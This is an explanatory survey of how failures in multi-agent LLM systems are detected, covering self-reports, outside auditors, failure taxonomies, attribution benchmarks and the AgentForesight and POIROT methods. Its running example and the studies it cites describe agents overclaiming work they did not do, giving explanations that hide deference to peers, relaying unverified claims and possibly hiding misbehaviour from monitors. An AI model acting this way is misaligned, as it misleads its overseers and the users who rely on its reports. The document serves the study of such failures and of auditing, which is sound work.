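# Self-reports and external evaluation as ways of detecting failures in multi-agent AI systems

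## How failures in multi-agent systems are reported and detected

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that exchange messages to finish a task. An agent here is a language model, usually with an assigned role, together with the software that gives it tools, channels to write to, and some memory of earlier steps. Companies and researchers use these systems to write and check software, answer questions that need several sources, and run office processes. When a run goes wrong, evidence about the failure can come from the agent that made the mistake, from other agents in the group, or from an evaluator that took no part. People can rarely read the full record of every run. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied more than 150 such records, which averaged over 15,000 lines each.

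Agents in some groups also deliberate: they read one another's answers over several rounds and may revise their own. One form of this is commonly called "debate". In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran thousands of debates, most of which followed the same procedure. Each agent first answered alone and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. From the second round on, it saw the others' answers, confidence scores and explanations. The debate stopped when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator (another language model) picked the final answer.

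Testing agents individually does not show how they will behave as a group. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe six ways a group can fail even when a single organisation controls all of it: errors that cascade from agent to agent, messages that get lost or misread, similar models with the same weaknesses, conformity, wrong assumptions about what another agent knows, and individually sensible goals that together produce a poor result. Shared weaknesses and conformity also make it less likely that one agent will notice what another has missed. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent "plans" only in the sense that it produces output that would count as planning if it came from a person. "Reports", "decides" and "agrees" should be read the same way.

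### A running example

Suppose a company uses four language models to check whether a new version of its payments service is ready for release. A coordinator takes the request, gives Worker A and Worker B 20 of the code's 40 files each, and writes the final answer. The workers can open files and run tests. A reviewer reads their findings and may send them back.

Worker A opens all 20 of its files, finds a rounding fault in the currency conversion and recommends holding the release. Worker B opens 14 of its 20 files, then writes that it has reviewed all of them and found nothing serious. One of the six unopened files contains a bug that sends some refunds twice. When the agents deliberate, Worker B and the reviewer favour release. Worker A reads their messages, switches to release and says that the rounding fault is minor on closer inspection. The coordinator tells the company that the team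 has reviewed all 40 files and that the service is ready. A week later, customers start receiving double refunds.

The software that runs the group of agents keeps a trace, a record of messages, tool calls and tool results. In this case, the trace lists 34 opened files.

### Three things an agent can report

The trace can confirm or refute Worker B's statement that it reviewed 20 files, since every opened file leaves a tool call and a result. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) bases a set of tests on this kind of comparison. It counts a file as touched when at least one line that occurs in no other file has entered the agent's context, and it defines overclaiming as reporting work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do. This criterion does not depend on the agent's intent or the quality of its work. But it is lenient,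 because an agent that has seen only the first line of a file has touched that file, even if the bug is on line 20, and the agent may not have examined every line in its context.

Worker A's explanation for its change of vote is a report of why it decided, and the trace cannot show whether that report is accurate. The trace shows that Worker A read two messages in favour of release and then changed its answer, which could reflect either a fresh look at the rounding fault or deference to the other agents. Written reasoning is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer, and testing for that takes an experiment. A researcher can restart Worker A from the same point with the other agents' recommendations removed or reversed, repeat this many times because outputs vary, and compare the votes. If Worker A switches only when its peers favour release, and its explanation never mentions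 them, the explanation omits the influence that changed its vote. A researcher with access to the model's internals can also try to read out its answer before it writes one.

After the double refunds, Worker A might say that the release went wrong because the reviewer never counted the files. This implies that the release would have gone better if the reviewer had counted them. To verify that, someone has to correct the suspected step, let the run continue from there and see whether the outcome improves. More than one step may pass this test. The bug would probably have surfaced if Worker B had opened the refund file, or if the reviewer had compared Worker B's claim with the tool calls. Researchers usually pick the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, which here points to Worker B.

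A worker that reports accurately on one of these matters may not report accurately on another. For example, it may correctly list the files it opened but misstate why it voted for release.

### Who reports, and how to score a detector

A self-report is an agent's statement about its own actions, reasoning or faults. A peer report is an agent's statement about another agent in the same system, such as a remark by the reviewer that Worker B was thorough. An outside evaluator is a person, model or program that judges a run without having taken part in it. Examples include an engineer who reads the trace, a script that compares claimed files with opened ones, and an LLM judge (a language model that scores or classifies the work of others). The reviewer in the example is not an outside evaluator, even though its job is checking, because it belongs to the group and took part in the deliberation.

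Any of these can serve as a detector of failures, and two rates measure its performance. Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags. It is easy to improve one rate by worsening the other, as Pitre and colleagues' tests of warning rules on 304 debates show. In 134 of these debates, the agents went on to agree before anyone had properly verified the answer. A rule that raised a warning whenever the agents gave more than one answer caught 97% of the 134 in advance. But only 45% of its warnings were right, which implies false alarms in roughly 94% of the other 170 debates. A statistical model trained on how answers and confidence scores moved between rounds was the better detector despite its lower recall. It caught 69% of the failures, with a false alarm rate of about 36% by the same arithmetic.

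### What goes wrong: the MAST taxonomy

Detecting failures requires some agreement on what counts as a failure. The usual starting point is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. Six experts read 150 traces from five systems, without a fixed list of categories, until further traces showed no new kinds of failure. Over three rounds, three annotators then independently labelled small batches of these traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. In the final rounds, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement.

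The result is a list of 14 failure modes in three groups.

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The work violates stated requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context drops out | 2.8% |
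| | Unawareness of termination conditions | Agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent guesses when data are unclear | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The group drifts from its objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
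| | Ignoring another agent's input | A recommendation has no effect | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's actions depart from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all checks | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but fails to validate the result | 9.1% |

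The shares add up to 100%, so they describe how the labelled failures divide, not how many runs contained each type. They are also less reliable than the kappa of 0.88 might suggest, because that figure measures agreement between human experts, who labelled 15 traces between them in the agreement rounds. Cemri and colleagues labelled the full collection of 1,642 traces from seven systems with an LLM judge, OpenAI's o1 model with the definitions and some worked examples in its prompt. Against expert labels, the judge reached a kappa of 0.77 and a recall of 0.77, so it missed nearly a quarter of the failures the experts had marked. The agents ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the percentages are probably more out of date than the categories.

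Identifying a failure mode also doesn't establish its cause. If a worker lacks a piece of information, a colleague may have withheld it, the worker may have ignored it, or it may have dropped out of the conversation history. Cemri and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.63 between modes with similar symptoms, and they warn that an automated evaluator may confuse the causes. MAST has no specific category for false reports. In the code review, the reviewer's approval is a clear case of incomplete verification, but Worker B's claim to have read everything fits no category exactly, though reasoning-action mismatch comes closest.

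### The 2026 catalogue of communication failures

MAST covers group work in general, including a good deal of programming, while the catalogue that Pitre and colleagues published in October 2026 concentrates on deliberation. They ran 7,300 tasks in finance, medicine, ethics, coding and multi-step question answering, typically with groups of three, five or seven open-weight models. Of these runs, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer. The catalogue consists of the 3,211 traces in which the wrong answer came after more than one round. A trace can have several labels.

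| Category | Traces | Share of the 3,211 | Most frequent failure within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 3,046 | 94.9% | Persistent wrong framing after a correction (1,993) |
| Consensus or decision | 2,677 | 83.4% | Premature consensus (1,913) |
| Coordination or orchestration | 1,702 | 53.0% | Moderator or hierarchy failure (1,379) |
| Tool or evidence use | 1,430 | 44.5% | Failure to retrieve or match evidence (715) |
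| Reasoning or task understanding | 1,390 | 43.3% | Unsupported assumption or guessing (764) |
| Communication or deliberation | 456 | 14.2% | Low-signal contribution (186) |

Premature consensus, in which agents converge too early or follow the majority without verifying the answer, appears in 1,913 traces, while sycophancy appears in one. These counts look hard to reconcile because the definition of sycophancy covers agents that flatter or defer to another agent, a user or the majority instead of evaluating a claim.

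The labelling procedure accounts for much of the gap. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, turned each failed trace into a short card and then proposed three to eight tags for what had gone wrong, with evidence for each. The prompt for this step listed some preferred labels, which included premature consensus but not sycophancy. The model then assigned each tag to one broad category and one label within it. (Tags that fitted no category were clustered, and GPT-4.1-mini reviewed the clusters for possible new labels.) A tag about an agent that followed the majority would fit the definitions of both premature consensus and sycophancy, but it could receive only one of these labels because the first is classed as a consensus failure and the second as a communication failure. In the largest subtype of premature consensus, with 1,053 traces, agents agreed because others agreed or took the consensus itself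 as evidence. This subtype probably includes much of what another researcher might call sycophancy. Measuring deference properly requires a conformity experiment, which varies what an agent sees of its peers' answers.

Human checks support the common labels. Three annotators read each of 200 randomly chosen traces and first described the errors in their own words, and 93.4% of the errors they described matched a detailed label in the catalogue. On the detailed labels, the automatic procedure scored 0.84 against the settled human judgement on micro-F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added labels and gives frequent labels the most weight. These checks provide almost no evidence about the rare labels, because a sample of 200 had only about a 6% chance of including the one sycophancy trace.

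The card prompt also presupposed failure by asking what had gone wrong. Pitre and colleagues therefore labelled 500 successful debates as well, using a prompt that did not reveal the outcome. The labelling model found at least one error in 91.2% of them, so a detector that flagged every such error would have a false alarm rate above 90%. Some labels separate successes from failures much better than others. Premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successes and 71% of comparable failures, and persistent wrong framing in 8% and 60%, while reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both. Part of these gaps may be an artefact of the different prompts used for the two sets, so the researchers interpret only the large gaps.

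### Failures that leave little or no mark

Both taxonomies depend on what agents openly wrote and did, but an agent's answer can change without any visible sign. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compares the answers that agents write in a debate with private answers read out from the model, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B. On questions of verifiable knowledge, all the changes caused by debate were already fixed once the agent had read its peers' messages, before it wrote anything. On public policy and moral trade-offs, the private answer changed more often than the written one, by 15 to 20 percentage points. A worker in the code review could similarly keep recommending a hold in writing after its private answer had changed to release. On those policy and moral topics, private answers changed less in debate than without any communication, by up to 19 points, so not all of the hidden changes are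 due to persuasion.

Conversely, a trace can contain a lot of argument that has little effect on the agents' answers. Across six settings in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), agents ended a debate with the option they had started with in 92.2 to 96.6% of cases. Instructing one agent to oppose the other made the disagreement more explicit, but the agents who received the opposing messages changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in ordinary debates. An auditor who finds objections in a trace therefore cannot infer that they had any effect. Premature consensus can still be frequent when agents rarely change their answers, because a group may start out agreeing on the same wrong one.

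Agents' stated confidence does not reveal when they have agreed on a wrong answer. In the debates run by Pitre and colleagues, average confidence rose by about 10 points, to 89, when the group ended up wrong, and by about 6 points, to 93, when it ended up right.

If no agent checks a claim, the record has no entry to show that the check was missed. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, each with private files. No agent in these runs went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim. Some false claims also look just like honest ones. In a legal task, one agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it, but a colleague it had never contacted had the report. The messages alone cannot show whether such a statement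 is a mistake or a deception. Telling the two apart requires logs of the surrounding environment, which show who held which file, and even these have gaps that can make a true statement look like a fabrication.

A good result can also hide a failure. In one negotiation that Shekkizhar and colleagues describe, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement and passed all ten checks on the outcome, although the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information. Some commercial products don't provide a full trace to inspect, which is why Cemri and colleagues had to leave the agent platform Manus out of their failure analysis.

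### Three views on whom to believe

One response is to use an outside evaluator, which can read all the agents' messages side by side and has had no part in whatever consensus they reached. *AgentForesight* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this evaluation during the run. After each step, a separate auditor model either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that names the agent and the step. In the code review, such an auditor might have stopped the run at Worker B's report, before the coordinator passed it on.

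*POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the agents diagnose failures themselves. They assess the run separately and then vote in private on which component caused the failure. The paper objects that a single evaluator has to master the subject and hold the whole history in one context, which long runs can make impossible. Each agent already has the context of its own part and the knowledge that goes with its role.

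The strictest view is to believe no statement, whoever makes it, until a record confirms it. Someone would have to check Worker B's claim against the tool calls before accepting it, and the coordinator's assurance about 40 files would also need checking. Smyth and colleagues argue for checking agents' final answers against their traces, and they cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The rule is easier to apply to reports of what an agent did than to reports of why it decided to do it, since there may be no record of its reasons.

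## The case for an outside evaluator

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang and colleagues give four reasons for not letting agents audit their own work. Checking a run is easier than producing one, because the agents have to plan, search, calculate and coordinate, while an auditor only has to judge whether the work is still on track. A model that re-examines its own reasoning uses the same parameters that made the reasoning seem plausible, so it tends to miss the same error. Reflection also competes with the task and may lead an agent to replace a correct step with a wrong one. Finally, a company can retrain or replace a separate auditor without changing the agents.

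The argument is strongest in the code review. An auditor can catch Worker B's false claim just by comparing the 14 files the worker opened with the 20 in the report, without knowing anything about refunds. If the company asks Worker B to reflect instead, the answer comes from the same model, with a statement that the review is complete already in its context.

### Is checking easier than doing the work?

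Counting opened files is much easier than reviewing them, but some checks take nearly as much work as the task. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the question was about a hotel's location, and the search agent returned the hotel's name. Anyone can spot that error by rereading the question. In another run, the search agent returned the town of Horwich when the correct answer was Bolton. Zhang and colleagues' auditor cannot run searches, so it has to rely on whatever clues the run contains.

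Large general-purpose models were also poor auditors when given only instructions. GPT-4.1 raised a false alarm in 86% of sound runs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 43%. AgentForesight-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this task, did so in 2.4%. The agents it audited ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a more capable model than the one AgentForesight-7B started from. A small model can therefore check a stronger model's work, but this one needed training on about 1,900 labelled runs.

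### Does a separate auditor escape the agents' assumptions?

Zhang and colleagues cite a comparison of two outside evaluators as evidence against self-reflection. One is AgentForesight-7B, a trained auditor, and the other is based on Reflexion, a technique in which a model criticises its own output. In this comparison, the Reflexion method judged runs by GPT-5.4-mini, so no agent judged its own work. Both evaluators start from the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B. On a 100-point score for naming the exact step of an error without raising false alarms, AgentForesight-7B scored 66.4 and the Reflexion method 23.4. Training explains most of the gap, since the same base model scored 61.0 after ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled examples.

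The argument depends on the auditor's parameters being independent of the agents'. They are independent when a Qwen model audits GPT-5.4-mini, but not when a company audits its agents with a new session of the same model. A new session removes the agent's role instructions and earlier statements, which may help, but any blind spots from training remain.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a different model adds more than a second copy of the same model. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several LLM judges that mark the faulty steps in failed runs. Repeated samples from one model disagreed much less than different models did. Panels of three different models also matched human experts better than three samples from the best single model, with scores of up to 0.50 against 0.44 on hand-designed systems, where 1 is a perfect match.

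However, these results concern agreement between auditors, while the premise is about auditors and agents. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge runs, many of them from agents that also ran on GPT-4o. It also tried o1 and DeepSeek R1 on some of the runs, and neither was consistently better. A direct test would compare equally capable auditors on the same runs, some sharing the agents' model and others not. *AgentForesight* cannot provide this test because none of its auditors ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Using a different model for the auditor is a sensible precaution, but its benefit is uncertain, and LLM judges have their own biases.

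### Interference and replacement

Zhang and colleagues write that reflection can disrupt a group when an agent revises a correct step into a wrong one, or changes a finding after other agents have acted on it. They cite earlier research on self-correction for this and do not measure either effect. An outside auditor avoids this disruption only if it seldom interrupts sound work, and GPT-4.1 would interrupt most of it.

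The researchers tested whether alarms help a failing run. After an alarm, the software rewound the run to just before the suspected step, gave the suspected agent the auditor's diagnosis and let the system continue. This rescued 107 of 163 failed runs, compared with 98 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the auditor and 72 with GPT-4.1. The test did not include sound runs, which a false alarm might have spoiled, or agents that reflect on their own work. It also had no control in which the system resumed from the same point without a diagnosis, so some of the 107 might have recovered without one.

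The claim that an auditor can improve on its own has better support. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream2Discern*, trained a new auditor on the *AgentForesight* runs without changing the agents. During training, they altered the auditor's weights slightly to make the recorded runs harder to classify, and then trained it to classify them correctly anyway. The result predicted whether a run would fail with over 90% weighted accuracy on two benchmarks, up to 11 points better than the strongest competing auditor. (It does not name a step or an agent, so this figure is not comparable with the scores above.)

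Zhang and colleagues recommend updating the separate auditor as the agents change. They also keep its verdicts out of the agents' training, because earlier research found that models trained against a monitor can learn to hide misbehaviour from it.

### The decisive error

An auditor that has to name the decisive error needs a more exact definition of it. In slightly simplified notation, let s₁, …, sₙ be the steps of a failed run, and let Ω be a function that returns 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step d as:

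d = min { k : Ω(s₁, …, sₖ₋₁, c, r) = 1 for some correct step c and some continuation r }

Here c replaces the original step k, and r is any continuation the agents could produce from that point. The steps before k stay as they were.

A shortened version of the code review shows how this works. It leaves out Worker A's own review, which was sound, and the run counts as a success if the final report identifies the refund bug.

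| Step | What happens | Correction | Could the run then succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The coordinator assigns the files | None needed | Not applicable |
| 2 | Worker B opens 14 files and claims 20 | Open the other six | Yes, Worker B could find the bug |
| 3 | The reviewer approves the report | Compare it with the tool calls and send it back | Yes, Worker B could then find the bug |
| 4 | Worker A drops its objection | Keep recommending a hold | Only if another agent then looks for more faults |
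| 5 | The coordinator announces that the service is ready | Count the files and send the work back | Yes, though late |

Steps 2, 3 and 5 pass the test, and step 4 might. The earliest is step 2, so the decisive error is Worker B's.

Taken literally, the formula can select a step that wasn't wrong. For example, the coordinator could have told the workers at step 1 to list every file they opened. That instruction would also have been correct and might have saved the run, in which case the formula would select step 1 even though the coordinator made no mistake there. In practice, researchers also require that the step contain a substantive error.

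*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the failure step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. It treats a run as recoverable as long as a later agent has the job of catching the error. In the example, the reviewer had that job, so the blame moves from Worker B at step 2 to the reviewer at step 3. Both answers are reasonable, but an evaluator that gives one will lose marks on a benchmark that uses the other.

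Agents' outputs also vary, so one successful rerun is weak evidence. *Dream2Discern* changed an action or a tool response in failed runs and let the agents continue, and 85.7% of the verified continuations succeeded. The figure depends on the choice of edits, but it suggests that many failed runs have more than one step where a change can lead to recovery.

Stricter methods compare success rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes another method, ReplayRCA, which pairs each changed action with a placebo run that repeats the original action. If the code review succeeded in 8 of 10 reruns with Worker B's step corrected and in 6 of 10 with the step unchanged, the correction would explain only a small part of the successes.

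### Naming the agent and step after a failure

The first benchmark for failure attribution was Who&When, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, some designed by hand and others assembled by software. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step over three rounds, and settled disagreements by discussion. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of the labels and initially disagreed on about 20%.

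The researchers had an LLM judge read the whole run at once, read one step at a time until it found the error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining steps contained it. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent but only 14.2% for naming the step. Naming the agent is easier partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps.

Later work suggests that the labels and prompts account for some of the low step accuracy. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 of the runs. They considered 14 of the labels uncertain, and for 7 of these they found no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answer matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. On the hand-designed systems, numbering the steps and adding a reminder of the labelling rules raised GPT-4o's step accuracy from 6% to 24%.

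Some runs may not have a single decisive error. Nine of the 14 uncertain runs contained several attempts at the task, each of which could fail for its own reason. Ma and colleagues also found that different corrections could independently repair the same run.

Experts disagree even more when they can mark any number of steps. Three of them did so for 289 failed runs in the benchmark by In and colleagues. Of the steps that at least one expert marked as faulty, all three marked only 16.2%, and just one marked 56.1%. Some of this disagreement arises because the experts did not have to pick the earliest decisive step. In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks understated how well LLM judges perform. They are probably right, but their score measures how closely a judge's ranking of steps matches the experts' votes, and a judge can score fairly well without finding the decisive error.

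Another way to avoid uncertain labels is to cause the failure deliberately. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the original benchmark, replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects an error. It contains 12,326 failed runs and includes only errors that turned a success into a failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). The cause of each failure is therefore known, but injected errors may not resemble the mistakes that agents make on their own.

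### What fuller traces add

The traces in Who&When record agents' outputs but not all of their inputs. A trace like this from the code review would show Worker B's report but not the exact instructions it received. If the coordinator's message had left out six files, the coordinator would have made the original error. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

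The TraceElephant benchmark has 220 failed runs from three systems, one of which is a single agent with separate planning and tool-use components. A program between the agents and their language models records every request and reply. Each trace therefore includes the instructions and conversation history an agent saw, along with tool results and details of the system's design. Three experts labelled the runs. Before discussion, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Like kappa, alpha corrects for chance.

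The main evaluator was an agent running on GPT-4o that could look up individual steps and knew the correct answer to the task.

| What the evaluator had | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Most of the gain came from the fuller record. Rerunning added little, perhaps because the procedure was limited. The evaluator proposed up to three suspected steps, reran each with guidance to avoid the error, and observed only the next three steps. This shows whether the agents' immediate behaviour improves, but not whether the run would have succeeded.

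The evaluator did worse without the correct answer, which a company often won't have. With the full trace but not the answer, it named the right agent in 59% of runs and the right step in 26%. Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs several specialists, where step accuracy was 8% for failures in the first third of a run and 52% for those in the last third. Fuller traces are also longer, which strengthens POIROT's objection that a single evaluator may not be able to fit a whole run in its context.

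### Auditing while the run continues

All of these methods start from a run that is known to have failed. An online auditor such as AgentForesight-7B doesn't have that information and must decide whether to continue or raise an alarm based only on the task and the steps so far. An alarm can name any step the auditor has already seen, and the first alarm ends the audit.

In the five-step run, the right verdict after step 1 is to continue. After step 2, the auditor should raise an alarm that names step 2 and Worker B. If it misses the error at first, it can still name step 2 after seeing the reviewer's approval at step 3, before the coordinator announces anything. An auditor can therefore name the right step late, so a good score for naming the step does not guarantee an early warning.

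Training such an auditor requires both sound and failed runs, with the decisive error marked in each failed run. Zhang and colleagues built AFTRAJ-2K, a collection of 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 failed ones from coding, mathematics and web research. A run counted as sound only if its answer matched the reference, it had no tool errors, and a GPT-5.4 judge rated every turn as consistent with its goal.

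About 65% of the failures came from injected errors. The researchers took a successful run, replaced one turn with a faulty one, such as a calculation slip or a misread test result, and kept the run only if it then failed. In one coding run, all the tests had passed, but the replacement turn had the testing agent report an off-by-one error, and the run ended with a false report that the code was faulty. The method builds on *AgenTracer*, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18%.

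The remaining 35% or so were natural failures, which GPT-5.4 labelled by voting. In five separate calls, the model proposed candidates for the decisive error. In three further calls, it checked whether each proposed step existed, contained a substantive error, caused the failure and was the earliest such step. A candidate qualified if at least two of the three checks each confirmed all four points, and the qualifying candidate with the most support became the label.

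### Training the auditor

In the first of two training stages, the researchers cut each failed run at two points, just before the decisive error and just after it. The correct verdict is to continue in the shorter version and raise an alarm in the longer one. They sampled verdicts from the base model and trained it to prefer the correct one. Because the two versions differ by a single turn, the model has to learn what that turn changes.

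The second stage used reinforcement learning to make the alarms more precise. The model produced eight verdicts for each example, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. A correct "safe" verdict earned 1 point, while an alarm on a sound run or a "safe" verdict after an error cost 1 point. Badly formatted answers also lost points. For a justified alarm, part of the reward depended on naming the right agent and part on how close the named step p was to the decisive step d:

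step reward = exp(−(p − d)² / 2σ²)

The reward is 1 when p equals d and falls as the difference between them grows, at a rate set by σ. The base model scored 21.1 out of 100. The first stage alone raised the score to 35.6, the second alone raised it to 50.4, and both together raised it to 66.4.

### Results against larger models

The 100-point scale is Exact-F1, which combines the share of failed runs in which the auditor named the exact step with the share of all its alarms that were for the exact step. AgentForesight-7B beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the larger models, by 19.9 percentage points. On average, the step it named was also three times closer to the labelled step. For the 332 test runs, the published percentages correspond to the following counts.

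| | AgentForesight-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs with an alarm, out of 163 | 125 | 142 |
| Sound runs with an alarm, out of 169 | 4 | 73 |
| Failed runs with the exact step named | 97 | 88 |
| Exact step named as soon as it occurred | 47 | 67 |
| Exact-F1 | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| Average distance from the labelled step | 0.59 | 1.77 |

Most of AgentForesight-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes from raising fewer false alarms. It identified the exact step in only nine more runs, and it missed more failures, with a recall of 77% against 87%. It was also slower to raise the alarm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro does better if the alarm has to come at the moment of the error, and the two find about the same number of errors if it may come one turn later. A one-turn delay would be harmless in the code review, but not if Worker B's step had itself sent out refunds.

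The labels from GPT-5.4 make the result less certain. The researchers did not confirm them by correcting the step and rerunning the system, so for about a third of the failures, the score measures agreement with GPT-5.4's judgment. The eight calls all went to one model, so they did not produce eight independent judgments. The judges had the correct answers, which helps, but they came from the same model family as the agents and may have missed some of the same errors. AgentForesight-7B was also trained on labels from these judges, while the larger models received only instructions, so part of its lead may come from having learned how GPT-5.4 attributes failures.

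AgentForesight-7B's lead over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is smallest in web research, where the judges labelled most of the failures (322 of 470). It was 7 points ahead there, compared with 27 in mathematics and 30 in coding, where most or all of the errors were injected. Web research may be harder to audit, but the trained model may also have learned to recognise the style of the injected errors, some of which plainly contradict the line before them.

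The false alarm rate of 2.4% was also measured on unusually clean runs, because the filters had removed successes with visible flaws. Ordinary successes are messier, as Pitre and colleagues found when they labelled successful debates.

On Who&When, which has human labels, the trained auditor AgentForesight-7B has a reported step accuracy of 57.7%, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages fit 15 correct steps out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that the researchers scored each model only on the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, GPT-4.1 found one more error than AgentForesight-7B. Every run in Who&When failed, so GPT-4.1's readiness to raise alarms could not lead to false ones.

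## The case for asking the agents themselves

POIROT has the agents diagnose a failed run themselves, so that no single evaluator has to master both the subject and the whole record. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, who developed it, say that relying on one evaluator also means designing a new one for each field and risking a wrong verdict from a single misreading. They acknowledge that strong LLM judges agree with people more than 80% of the time on open-ended tasks, but argue that a judge needs careful engineering before it can act as an expert on specialised work.

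Each agent rereads only the part of the log that involves it. In the code review, Worker B's part contains both its 14 tool calls and its claim to have reviewed 20 files. Worker B could find the mismatch in this short record, while an evaluator would have to find it in everything four agents wrote.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues don't propose relying on the agent at fault. POIROT questions every agent and treats their disagreements as evidence.

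### POIROT's five phases

In Phase I, a language model reads a description of the system and lists every component that could cause a failure, including software, hardware and people. For the code review, these might be the coordinator, Worker A, Worker B, the reviewer, the testing software, the code repository and the employee who made the request. For each component, the model also describes what the log would look like if that component were at fault. If Worker B were at fault, the log might show that its tool calls do not support a claim it made about files.

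In Phase II, each agent learns that something has gone wrong and rereads its part of the log. Without seeing the other agents' assessments, it reports whether it fulfilled its role, quotes evidence of anything odd in its own or its peers' behaviour, and names any suspects.

In Phase III, the software gives all the agents a summary of the reports, which lists the components that more than one agent has flagged. The agents then question one another. Each must consult its peers before voting, and the software requires a vote after eight calls to the language model.

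In Phase IV, each agent votes privately, writing a 1 for every component it holds responsible and a 0 for the rest. Under the instructions, it should mark the root cause and leave out components that merely passed the error on. It should mark several components only if they failed independently, and none if it saw no clear anomaly.

In Phase V, the software weights the votes and adds them up. The components with the highest scores become the group's answer.

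### How the votes count

The weights favour agents that accuse themselves, on the reasoning that an agent has the most direct knowledge of its own failings. Each agent i has a position vector pᵢ, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. Let vᵢ be its vote, N the number of components, and d the number of places in which pᵢ and vᵢ differ. The weight of the vote is

wᵢ = β + ½(1 − d/N)

where β = 0.25 guarantees every agent some influence. The score of component j is the sum of the weights of all votes that mark it:

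Sⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ)ⱼ

With seven components, as in the code review, the weights are as follows.

| The agent accuses | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Only itself | 0 | 0.75 |
| Itself and one other component | 1 | 0.68 |
| One other component | 2 | 0.61 |
| Two other components | 3 | 0.54 |

Suppose Worker B accuses itself, the reviewer accuses Worker B, Worker A accuses the reviewer, and the coordinator accuses nobody. Worker B's vote, (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), matches its position vector, so it has a weight of 0.75. The reviewer's vote differs from the reviewer's position vector in two entries, so it has a weight of 0.25 + ½(1 − 2/7), or about 0.61. Worker A's vote has the same weight because it also differs in two entries. Worker B therefore scores 1.36 and the reviewer 0.61. An unweighted count also ranks Worker B first, by two votes to one.

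This is typical, because only one agent can accuse itself of any given fault, and in a system with seven components, a self-accusation adds just 0.14 to the weight of that agent's vote. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues recounted all the votes without weights, and no attribution changed for any benchmark, model or protocol version. They conclude that the weights are unnecessary. The bonus was too small to affect the outcome, so the comparison doesn't show whether self-accusations deserve extra trust.

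### The BLAME benchmark

To test POIROT on specialised work, the researchers built BLAME, a set of runs from two systems into which they injected faults. In RehabTeam, three agents plan therapy for a child with cerebral palsy who uses a robotic exoskeleton. A fault can come from the agents, the exoskeleton's sensors, the patient, the parent or the communication channels. In TradingAgents, twelve agents analyse a share, debate whether to buy it and assess the risk. The 15 possible sources of a fault include the agents and the system's memory, workflow and data feeds.

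| System | Faulty component | Injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| RehabTeam | Diagnosis doctor | Understates the patient's pain and dismisses the plan designed for the patient's profile |
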